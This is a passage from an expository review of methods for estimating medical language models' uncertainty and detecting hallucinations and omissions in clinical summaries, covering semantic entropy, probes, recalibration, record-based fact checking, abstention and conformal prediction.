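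Longer answers are harder because the developer has to combine many token probabilities into one, and every way of doing so has problems. Multiplying them gives longer answers lower scores, while averaging them can hide doubt about the one token that mattered. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, give the example of a wrong diagnosis of anticholinergic toxicity, which the model wrote as five tokens, "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model was very unsure about "Ant", but the rest of the phrase was nearly inevitable after that, so the average was a reassuring 0.754. Token probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model may be certain of a diagnosis but split between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

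The probability of the final answer letter is probably a less reliable measure of confidence when a model writes out its reasoning first. By the time it reaches the letter, the model has usually settled on an option in its reasoning, so the letter may get a high probability even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different option.

A token probability also differs from the probability that a patient has a disease, although the two are easy to confuse. Doctors call the chance of disease before a test result the pre-test probability. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of sepsis and a doctor asks a model for a yes-or-no answer. "Yes" is the better answer, so a model could reasonably put 99% of its probability on the word "yes", even though the patient's chance of sepsis is still 60%.

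*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study of 660 hospital patients, shows how badly this can go. The token probabilities were all close to 33%, so the ECE for one of the models, Mistral-7B, mostly reflected how common each disease was: 0.07 for sepsis (43% of patients), 0.18 for arrhythmia (16%) and 0.21 for heart failure (11%). Asking the models for a percentage was no better, with a mean AUROC of 0.51. These were older models reading vital signs and laboratory values rather than exam questions, but the confusion between the two kinds of probability doesn't depend on a model's age.

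### Sampling several answers

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, at least some of those answers must be wrong. In sampling, the software therefore sends the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how far the answers agree. This works on any model, open or closed, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.

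The simplest measure of confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. In an early medical test, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) sampled 41 answers per question from Google's Flan-PaLM. When the researchers withheld answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%.

Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions, but free text may express one idea in many ways. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers according to meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the semantic entropy is

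H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a doctor asks for the most likely cause of a patient's sudden chest pain, and the software samples ten answers. Six mean pulmonary embolism, although some are worded as "PE" and others as "a clot in the lung". Three are pneumonia and one is pericarditis.

| Meaning | Answers | pₖ | −pₖ ln pₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Pneumonia | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
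| Pericarditis | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) if they all meant different things. A method that compared exact wording could give 2.30 even if all ten answers meant pulmonary embolism.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on general knowledge, life science and arithmetic questions with models that are now old. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True". The full version weights each group by the model's token probabilities, but the simpler version above, which only counts answers,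 did about as well and works on closed models.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the year of an event and others gave the exact date. The software put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Medicine has many such cases. For example, "bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia", but the reverse isn't true.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) is the broadest medical comparison, covering ten open models, 1,810 exam questions and eleven specialties. Each model wrote a full answer that included the letter of its chosen option. To measure semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten answers per question, shuffled the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. Semantic entropy did best overall, ahead of token probabilities and stated confidence. Token probabilities did much worse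 than in Bentegeac and colleagues' test, probably because in this study they covered a long answer instead of a single letter.

More accurate models didn't necessarily have better signals. In a version of the test with more randomness, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was right 42% of the time, and its semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.868. The reasoning model s1.1-32B was right 84% of the time, but its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.852. Mistral-7B's AUROC was only 0.665.

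Results also varied by specialty. For GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately, the AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, but each figure rests on only about 15 wrong answers, so much of the difference could be chance. In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.50, and every model in the study got only about 27% to 35% of the questions right, where random guessing would get 25%. The same models did far better in every other specialty. A faulty answer key would produce this pattern, though the subject may also be hard for language models.

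Testoni and Calixto also tried an alternative to sampling that needs only one answer from a reasoning model. They counted the tokens in the model's written reasoning, the questions it asked itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". They trained a simple formula on 40% of the questions to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. On the remaining questions, the formula performed nearly as well as semantic entropy. Both models they tested made more errors when their reasoning was longer. But more frequent use of "Wait" was a sign of a wrong answer from one model and a right answer from the other, so a developer would have to refit the formula for each new model. Many providers of closed models also hide the full reasoning.

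*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested the newest models of any study that directly compares asking with sampling. It gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with images, 20 times each, and asked for a confidence percentage with every answer. It also tested a combined score, which is the share of samples that chose an option multiplied by their average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 samples choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48%. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

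| Model | Confidence stated with first answer | Share choosing the most common answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Sampling made a large difference for Gemini 3 Pro and little or none for the others. With only 94 cases, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the smaller differences mean little. The combined score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but the researchers devised it after seeing these data, and nobody has confirmed it on new cases. It also had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model. Part of that improvement comes from multiplying two percentages, which gives a lower number and so helps when the models are overconfident.

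GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but cost the same. About ten samples seemed to be enough, but even that is hard to justify for every question on a busy ward.

### When the model repeats its mistake

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample, so agreement between samples does not show that the answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutation. If a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, semantic entropy can detect the inconsistency. If the model had learned G12D from a faulty source, it would answer G12D every time and the entropy would be 0.

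Suppose a model makes 15 errors and repeats 9 of them in all ten samples. A warning system based on agreement can't distinguish those 9 from correct answers that also appear in all ten, so it can catch at most 6 of the 15 errors unless it warns about every answer, and taking 100 samples wouldn't help.

Models can easily repeat errors in medicine because some diseases are far more common in their training text than others. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only known symptom is fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model may answer "flu" almost every time. In the ultrasound study, Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent of the four models, and a majority vote over 20 of its answers was no more accurate than its first answers (68 cases right, compared with 70). The researchers suggest that it was repeating its errors.

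*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions written to provoke this kind of error. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which would normally suggest a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. The best models, all from 2024 or very early 2025, were right about half the time, compared with 66% for five physicians. The models' agreement across runs was much too high for that accuracy. The results show that small changes to the input are not enough to expose such errors, but not how common the errors are in practice, because the researchers wrote the questions to mislead models.

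A hospital therefore needs another check besides agreement. It could ask a model from a different developer the same question, since that model may not make the same error, or compare the answer with a source text.

### Training a probe

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. To build one, a developer runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves the activations for each answer, and trains the classifier on them. After that, each new answer needs only one model call and very little extra computation. Because the developer needs access to the activations, only the provider of a closed model can build a probe for it.

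*ShED-HD* (2025) describes two types of probe. An accuracy probe learns from reference labels. A semantic entropy probe, introduced in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), learns to predict the semantic entropy that would result from sampling many answers. It requires sampling only during training and doesn't need reference labels. But even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss the same repeated errors as semantic entropy itself.

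An accuracy probe could in principle catch repeated errors, because its training labels mark them as wrong. But it also learns any faults in those labels, and it may fail on questions unlike those in its training data. Farquhar and colleagues tested such a probe and found an average AUROC of 0.687, about 0.1 below that of semantic entropy. It did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. The mismatch would be much larger if a hospital trained a probe on exam questions and used it on discharge summaries.

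Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on activations, but to predict the patient's disease rather than whether the model's answer was wrong. It did far better than token probabilities or stated percentages. For sepsis, it almost matched a conventional classifier trained directly on the patients' data. So the model's activations held useful information about the patients that was missing from its answers. Still, the hospital could have obtained the same information more easily from the original data, without the language model.

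### Recalibrating on local data

Whichever method produces the confidence estimate, a hospital can correct it using its own cases. The hospital collects a sample of the model's answers with reference labels, groups them by raw confidence, and calculates each group's accuracy. The software then replaces the raw confidence of each new answer with the accuracy of its group. In the second row of the table of three signals, answers at 99% were right 95% of the time and answers at 90% were right 45% of the time. Recalibration would replace 99% with 95% and 90% with 45%, which gives the perfectly calibrated signal in the first row. If there are too few answers to fill the groups, the hospital can fit a smooth curve instead.

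The AUROC stays at 0.81 after the correction. It depends only on how the answers are ranked, and the ranking doesn't change as long as a higher raw number always becomes a higher corrected one. Recalibration therefore can't fix a signal that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It would have moved Gao and colleagues' token probabilities for sepsis from about 33% to about 43% for nearly every patient, without helping a doctor decide whom to treat.

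If a hospital corrects the model's confidence scores separately for cardiology and preventive medicine, a raw 90% might become 92% in one and 75% in the other. This changes how answers from the two specialties rank against each other, which may improve the overall AUROC because the corrections add information about specialty. The order within each specialty stays the same.

Local data matter because a correction based on exam questions may not suit the questions clinicians ask. But the hospital needs a fair number of labels. If 80 of 100 answers in a group are right, the margin of error on that 80% is about 8 percentage points. The hospital should repeat the process whenever the provider changes the model, because the old correction may no longer fit.

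Developers who can retrain a model can also train it to give better uncertainty estimates. In *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know*, Miller describes CURA, a framework from Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers fine-tuned three clinical language models on hospital notes to predict patients' risks, then trained them further so that uncertainty would be high for predictions likely to be wrong and low for the others. Calibration improved on all five prediction tasks, with no loss in the models' ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. These models predict a fixed set of outcomes, which is a much easier setting than open-ended questions.

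### Uncertainty about the patient

A model may be uncertain for two different reasons. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that a patient's pneumonia is bacterial. The record may not contain enough information, in which case an excellent specialist would also say 60%. Or the record may contain enough information, but the model lacks the knowledge to interpret it. In the first case, the clinician should order a test or ask the patient another question, while in the second, a further test might waste time and she should consult a guideline or a colleague.

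None of the four methods separates uncertainty in the case itself from uncertainty in the model by default. Ten samples that split six to four could reflect either one. A developer can partly separate them by asking for a full list of diagnoses with probabilities in each sample. If every sample gives "60% bacterial, 40% viral", the model is consistently describing an uncertain case. If six samples give "95% bacterial" and four give "95% viral", the uncertainty is more likely to be in the model. This only helps if the stated percentages are informative, and a model can also be consistently wrong about how uncertain a case is.

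Ren and colleagues studied the first kind of uncertainty by revealing cases bit by bit. They turned 583 cases from three datasets into dialogues or reports, and asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for a diagnosis after 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information. Accuracy rose fairly steadily as the models received more information. Of the 27 confidence methods they compared, asking the model to state its confidence as a number tracked this rise most reliably. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three datasets.

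This correlation is between averages at six levels of information, so it can't be compared directly with the other, much weaker-looking results for stated confidence. It shows that confidence rises as the record fills up, but not that confidence can be used to identify the wrong diagnoses at any given level. On that harder test, asking the model for its confidence did best on the two sets of dialogues, and sampling did best on the exam cases.

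Models also seem to need specific training to recognise that a diagnosis is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best off-the-shelf model scored 0.057 out of 1 for accuracy in recognising diagnostic uncertainty in hospital cases, while fine-tuned models scored between 0.594 and 0.658. The off-the-shelf models were open ones, such as a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and current models may well do better.

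Ren and colleagues propose MedConf, a method that looks directly for missing information. The model first makes a diagnosis. The software then retrieves passages about that disease from medical references, and the model uses them to list the expected symptoms and how important each one is. Next, the model marks each symptom as supported by what the patient said, contradicted by it, or missing, and gives a confidence score based on these marks. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is only 30 out of 100.

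With Llama-3.1 on one of the datasets, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other 27 methods. This comparison is generous because some of those methods did little better than chance. A developer would want to know how much MedConf improves on the best of them. MedConf also needs several model calls and a search for each answer. Its list of missing symptoms may still be more useful to a clinician than the score, because it suggests what to ask the patient next.

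## Finding unsupported statements in notes, summaries and answers

A confidence estimate depends on the model's own behaviour, so it tends to miss an error that the model makes every time. When a model summarises a patient's record or answers from published literature, software can instead compare the text with that source. A hallucination check splits the text into single claims, searches the source for passages relevant to each claim, determines whether those passages support it, and labels the original sentence with the result.

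Language models normally both split the text into statements and judge each one, usually as "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". The search for relevant passages typically matches by meaning as well as by wording.

### A four-sentence discharge summary

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. Her record lists a severe penicillin allergy, so her doctors treat her with levofloxacin, an unrelated antibiotic. A model drafts a four-sentence discharge summary, and the software splits it into nine claims.

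| Sentence in the draft | Claims | Best match in the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is 71 and had pneumonia in the right lower lung. | Age 71; pneumonia; right lower lung | Admission note, X-ray report | Supported |
| She received intravenous levofloxacin and improved within three days. | Intravenous levofloxacin; improvement within three days | Drug chart, progress notes | Supported |
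| She is going home on levofloxacin, amlodipine and warfarin. | Levofloxacin; amlodipine | Discharge medication list | Supported |
| | Warfarin | None | Not found |
| She needs a repeat chest X-ray in six weeks. | X-ray in six weeks | Discharge plan | Supported |

The software flags the word "warfarin", and the clinician can compare it with the medication list. If the software did not split the sentence into claims, it would have to give the whole sentence one rating, even though two-thirds of it is correct.

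But the check doesn't catch the missing penicillin allergy, because it only looks up claims in the draft, and the draft contains none about allergies. A clinician who deletes the warfarin and sees that everything else has support could easily conclude that the summary is safe. If the pneumonia came back, the woman's family doctor might then prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

The check would have caught the problem if the draft had said "no known drug allergies", because that is a claim the record contradicts. Wael Salloum of the clinical AI firm Mendel told MDedge that his team had seen summaries make this mistake.

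### Finding what the draft left out

To look for omissions, software has to split the record into facts and check whether the draft contains each one. But a good summary leaves out nearly all of the record. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise hospital stays with a median of 22 notes, each typically about 375 words long. The median summary was 164 words, roughly 2% of the length of the notes. A check that warned about every missing fact would be useless, so the software has to judge which facts matter, which is the same judgement the model got wrong when it wrote the draft.

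This is a serious gap, because omissions are at least as common as hallucinations in most studies that count both. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which the MedAgentBrief system drafted hospital summaries every night for 11 physicians. Epocrates reports that missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%), and that made-up content was rare (2%).

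MedAgentBrief omitted information for several reasons. Some events happened after the overnight draft, and a hospital could include these by updating the draft just before the physician signs it. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes, so the software needed access to them. In the remaining cases, the model failed to identify a detail as important, and only these omissions require a model that is better at identifying important details.

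A hospital can avoid that judgement for a few items, such as allergies, medication changes and pending test results, by requiring them in every summary. It can also copy them straight from the record, so an allergy list, for example, would need no hallucination check. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan whose developers took this approach with vital signs. Their model sometimes gave an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. They tightened the prompts and required nurses to review every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so the software now displays the vital signs directly.

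### How well VeriFact checks hospital summaries

VeriFact is the most thoroughly documented system for checking clinical text against a patient's own record. Chung and colleagues tested it on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. For each patient, they took the doctor's original account of the hospital stay and had an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, write another from the notes. They split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and other physicians settled disagreements. The labelling took 1,618 hours.

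VeriFact splits the patient's notes into facts in the same way. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, and Llama gives a verdict with a written reason. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels was 92.7% for whole sentences and 88.8% for single claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

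Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact with clinicians in a way that favours the software. They measured VeriFact against a label that pools several clinicians' opinions, but measured the clinicians against one another, and they suggest from the results that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts. If each clinician independently gets 90% of yes-or-no labels right, two of them will agree on only 82% of statements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). VeriFact's figures are also the best of 72 combinations of settings, although several other combinations did almost as well.

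The amount of evidence retrieved made the largest difference. With the settings that worked best for single claims, agreement was 70.9% when VeriFact retrieved five facts per claim and 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. A hospital whose check raises too many false alarms should probably examine the search before replacing the model that judges the claims.

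Hospitals need to know a warning system's sensitivity and positive predictive value for unsupported claims. These are better measures than overall agreement because most statements in a model-written summary are supported. If 950 of 1,000 claims are supported, software that marks every claim "supported" scores 95% for agreement but never warns anyone. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are hard to measure, however, because clinicians often disagree about unsupported claims. Among the claims in model-written summaries that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", agreement between clinicians was only 34%. This figure is low partly because the selection excludes every claim that all three clinicians considered supported. Even so, the labels seem to be least reliable for the claims that a warning system is meant to detect.

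### Why "not found" does not mean false

A search may find no support for a claim in the record because the model invented it, because the search missed the relevant passage, or because the claim is true but nobody wrote it down. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, argues that clinicians should distinguish between what someone observed, inferred and verified, and that an unverified statement is not necessarily false.

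In the VeriFact test, the doctors' own summaries contained many statements that the available notes could not confirm, because the doctors had talked to their patients and read notes from other wards, which the database lacks. VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' labels was at best about 65% for single claims from these summaries. Much of the disagreement was about whether a claim was "not supported", which in VeriFact covers contradictions and partial support, or "not addressed", meaning that the record doesn't mention it. Merging the two labels raised agreement to 79.2%.

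The meaning of "not found" therefore depends on who wrote the sentence. If a model had only the record to work from, a claim absent from the record is probably an invention or an inference. If a clinician added the sentence, it may be new information that belongs in the note. A hospital could run the check before the clinician edits the draft, or track who wrote each sentence. The meaning also depends on where the software looked. A discharge medication list is supposed to be complete, so the absence of warfarin from it is strong evidence of an error. The absence of a headache from the progress notes is much weaker evidence, and it means very little for a new patient whose old records are at another hospital.

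Models can also mistake a missing observation for a normal one. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 answers that a model gave to clinicians in African primary care. One answer stated that there were no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note had not mentioned hydration. A check should require evidence for "no signs of dehydration" just as it would for "signs of dehydration".

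### Hallucination rates for different tasks

Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because researchers define the term differently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content as a hallucination, so a wrong diagnosis can qualify even if every fact about the patient is right. They tested general and medical models on the Med-HALT hallucination benchmark. Physicians also marked errors in models' responses to three tasks based on published case reports: putting events in order, interpreting laboratory results and predicting the diagnosis.

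On the benchmark, models that were new in early 2025, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated fairly little to begin with and improved moderately when prompted to reason step by step. Older models, including specialised medical ones, often hallucinated more, but step-by-step reasoning, search results or changed instructions could help. Search results helped less when a model could not easily reconcile them with what it had already learned, so an answer may not follow a good source even when the model has access to it.

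Reported error rates also depend heavily on the unit counted, as they did with Asgari and colleagues' notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counted whole summaries of 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 hallucinated in 42% of them and omitted relevant information from 47%, though most of the errors had little potential for harm. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* instead counted phrases in rehabilitation reports.

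| Text | Unit | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from consultation transcripts (Asgari and colleagues) | Sentence | 1.47% |
| Advice to primary care clinicians (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*) | Answer | 3.4% |
| Rehabilitation reports (*Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*) | Phrase | 9.0% |
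| Emergency visit summaries, GPT-4 (Kornblith) | Summary | 42% |

The prompt can affect the error rate more than the task does. In the rehabilitation reports, the rate was 1.4% when the model wrote each section from a separate prompt, 6.3% when it wrote the whole report from a single prompt, and 18.7% for the remaining phrases, which came from other prompting methods. A developer may therefore prevent more errors by rewriting the prompt than by adding a check afterwards.

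### A summary tool in seven hospitals

The largest recent evaluation is of a tool built into the record system of Epic, a major supplier of hospital software. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted the evaluation as a preprint in August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the results. The tool produced 706 summaries in a seven-hospital health system. The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into individual claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

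That works out to about 60 claims and 7 flags per summary. If the tool showed a physician all seven flags, she would have to check seven passages in the record before using the summary, even though the summary is meant to spare her from reading the record.

Yesil Science's conclusion that nearly one in eight facts was fabricated is more precise than the evidence supports. In the five validation summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims and disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the same proportion held elsewhere, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. If all nine were missed errors, the true rate would be closer to 15%. Five summaries are also too few to represent the range of patients in seven hospitals. The result is good evidence that unsupported claims are common in this tool's summaries, but weaker evidence of their exact rate.

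The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, and a recent note may restate most of what matters. The main risk is a fact that appears only in a note the tool did not use. Comparing the summary with the selected notes alone would miss a contradiction in the rest of the record, so a check should search the full record even if the summarising tool does not.

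When the researchers regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so any verdicts on the first version would not carry over to the second. If the record supports a fact that appears in only one version, the other has left it out. Comparing several versions could therefore uncover some omissions, though not those that every version shares.

### What products show to clinicians

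The simplest feature is a link from each sentence to its source passage. The link makes checking faster but doesn't show whether the sentence is accurate, because a sentence can cite the right note and still misstate it. In the Stanford pilot, physicians never reported a citation error, although factual mistakes were fairly common.

Tools that answer general medical questions have to use published literature as their source. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* describes a tool that draws its answers only from the company's clinical reference, UpToDate. This keeps out unreliable websites, but the model can still misread a reliable page. In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the medical literature using GRADE, a standard framework for judging how certain a body of evidence is (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source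 Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A high grade means that the research is strong, not that the answer reports it correctly.

MDCalc, known for its online medical calculators, launched a separate checking layer called CrossCover in November 2026. *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes how CrossCover sits between the clinician and another company's AI tool and removes information that could identify the patient from the outgoing question. Its CrossCheck feature then compares the answer with established medical evidence to catch hallucinated guidance. There seem to be no independent figures yet for how many errors CrossCheck finds or how many false alarms it raises.

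Checking a statement against medical evidence catches different errors from checking it against the patient's record. MDCalc gives the example of a trainee doctor who wants to send a man home after a head injury without a scan, because the patient is "negative" under the Canadian CT Head Rule. The man is 65, and the rule treats anyone 65 or older as high risk. A comparison with his record would confirm every detail the trainee reported. Software would need both the rule and his age to find the mistake.

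Abridge makes software that writes notes from recorded visits. Its paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes nearly eliminating unsupported statements as within reach. Independent evidence on detection is still limited. Of the 21 sources that *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed, only five directly tested hallucinations, reliability or ways of reducing errors.

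### Errors that pass the check

VeriFact treats whatever is in the record as true. If an old note wrongly lists diabetes and a later note corrects it, the software may retrieve the old note and mark the error "supported". Copying and pasting makes this worse, because the same mistake can appear in a dozen notes and look well confirmed. Dates should help distinguish a correction from the earlier error, but Chung and colleagues infer that the judging model made little use of timing, because changing the order of the retrieved facts and how their times were shown had little effect on VeriFact's agreement with clinicians.

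A claim can also combine true facts into a false conclusion. VeriFact detected one such error in a summary that attributed a patient's intubation (the placement of a breathing tube in his windpipe) to worsening septic shock. According to the notes, doctors had intubated him for a procedure. But in another example from the same paper, VeriFact gave the verdict "supported" to a claim that a patient's altered mental state resulted from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. It cited a nursing note that he had taken the wrong drug. That note does not establish the cause, and infection was the likely explanation according to a physician's note among the retrieved facts.

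Flagging every inference would not work, because clinical notes contain many legitimate ones. In the rehabilitation reports, reviewers classed 19.7% of phrases as deductions and 9.0% as hallucinations, so a check that flagged both would mark more than a quarter of all phrases. It might be better to label deductions separately and show the facts behind them, so that the clinician can judge the reasoning.

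Some mistakes come from the check itself. In the VeriFact test, a sentence in one summary listed several investigations, including an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), and then several conditions for which they had found no evidence. The software split this reasonable sentence into separate claims, including the nonsensical claim that the echocardiogram had shown no infection around the eyes.

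If the same model writes and checks the text, it may repeat its own misreading. In the African primary care study, a model read "FGC" in a clinician's note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A checker that expanded the abbreviation in the same way would rate the statement as fully supported. VeriFact used one model to write the text, split it into statements and judge them. Its agreement with clinicians was high, but Chung and colleagues did not try a different model as the judge, so it is unclear how many errors were missed because the same model did all three tasks.

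Checking also takes time. In the VeriFact test, the software first had to split all of the patient's notes into facts, then run a separate search and give a verdict for each claim in the summary. The median model-written summary contained 28 claims. A hospital can do most of this overnight, but the record keeps changing. If a doctor stops a drug at nine in the morning, the summary may still list it with a "supported" verdict from midnight. When the clinician opens the draft to sign it, the hospital would need to add the new notes and repeat at least the checks on medications and test results.

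## Letting the model decline to answer

The strictest way for a hospital to use an uncertainty signal is to withhold every answer that scores badly. A model can also decline on its own, by choosing an "I don't know" option or writing that it needs more information. Both count as abstention. A model that rarely declines on its own may still have a confidence score that software can use to withhold its wrong answers.

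### Trading answers for accuracy

In selective answering, the software shows answers whose confidence is above a cut-off and withholds the rest. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The software withholds the 200 least certain, which include 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones. Clinicians then see 80% of the answers, and the error rate among those falls from 10% to 5% (40 of 800).

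Repeating this at other cut-offs gives a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the shown answers against coverage. The last two rows below continue the example with made-up figures.

| Answers withheld | Coverage | Right answers lost | Errors still shown | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 80% | 140 | 40 | 5% |
| 400 | 60% | 321 | 21 | 3.5% |
| 600 | 40% | 512 | 12 | 3% |

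The first 200 refusals withhold about two right answers for each error, while the last 200 withhold about 21. The curve flattens because the model gave the remaining errors with high confidence. Like the AUROC, the curve depends only on how the answers are ranked, so recalibration usually leaves it unchanged.

Real curves can be much less favourable. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models clinical cases with varying amounts of information missing. On MedQA cases without answer options, a model they had trained to judge its evidence was right 99% of the time when it answered only the 10% of cases it was most confident about. When it answered the most confident half, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the same model before training.

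### Conformal prediction

A cut-off that worked on past answers comes with no promise about future ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set of answers, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Statisticians call this rate "coverage" too, but it is different from the share of questions that a model answers. For a 90% guarantee with 100 calibration cases, the procedure is:

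1. Run the model on 100 cases with known answers that it has not trained on.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave the right answer from 1. If the right answer got 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 91st. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, keep every answer that would score 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

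If the model gives a new patient with chest pain a 60% probability of pulmonary embolism, 25% of pneumonia, 10% of pericarditis and 5% of a heart attack, the set contains pulmonary embolism and pneumonia. The software could show both diagnoses, or abstain whenever the set contains more than one.

The rule uses the 91st score because a new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions before, between and after the 100 calibration scores. It falls at or below the 91st score in 91 of those positions, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score would give only 89.1%. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The rule works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

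The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are adults, whose sets contain the right answer 93% of the time, and 100 are children, whose sets contain it 63% of the time. The overall figure is 90%, so the guarantee is met, but a paediatrician would get sets that miss the right answer for more than a third of her patients. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. If a cancer centre uses a cut-off calibrated at a general hospital, its patients may have quite different scores, in which case the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

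The 90% guarantee can hold even when more than 10% of single answers are wrong. Of 1,000 sets, 100 may miss the right answer. If 600 sets contain just one answer and all 100 misses are among them, about 17% of the answers that clinicians see are wrong.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found such a gap on MedQA. They calibrated one cut-off for all questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers shown, but the actual rate was 15.7%. The questions included easier and harder groups with different error rates. Setting a cut-off for each group worked better, but when they pooled calibration questions from two exams, no cut-off met any of their targets. They conclude that a hospital would have to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate when its mix of patients changes.

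### Deleting facts and removing the right option

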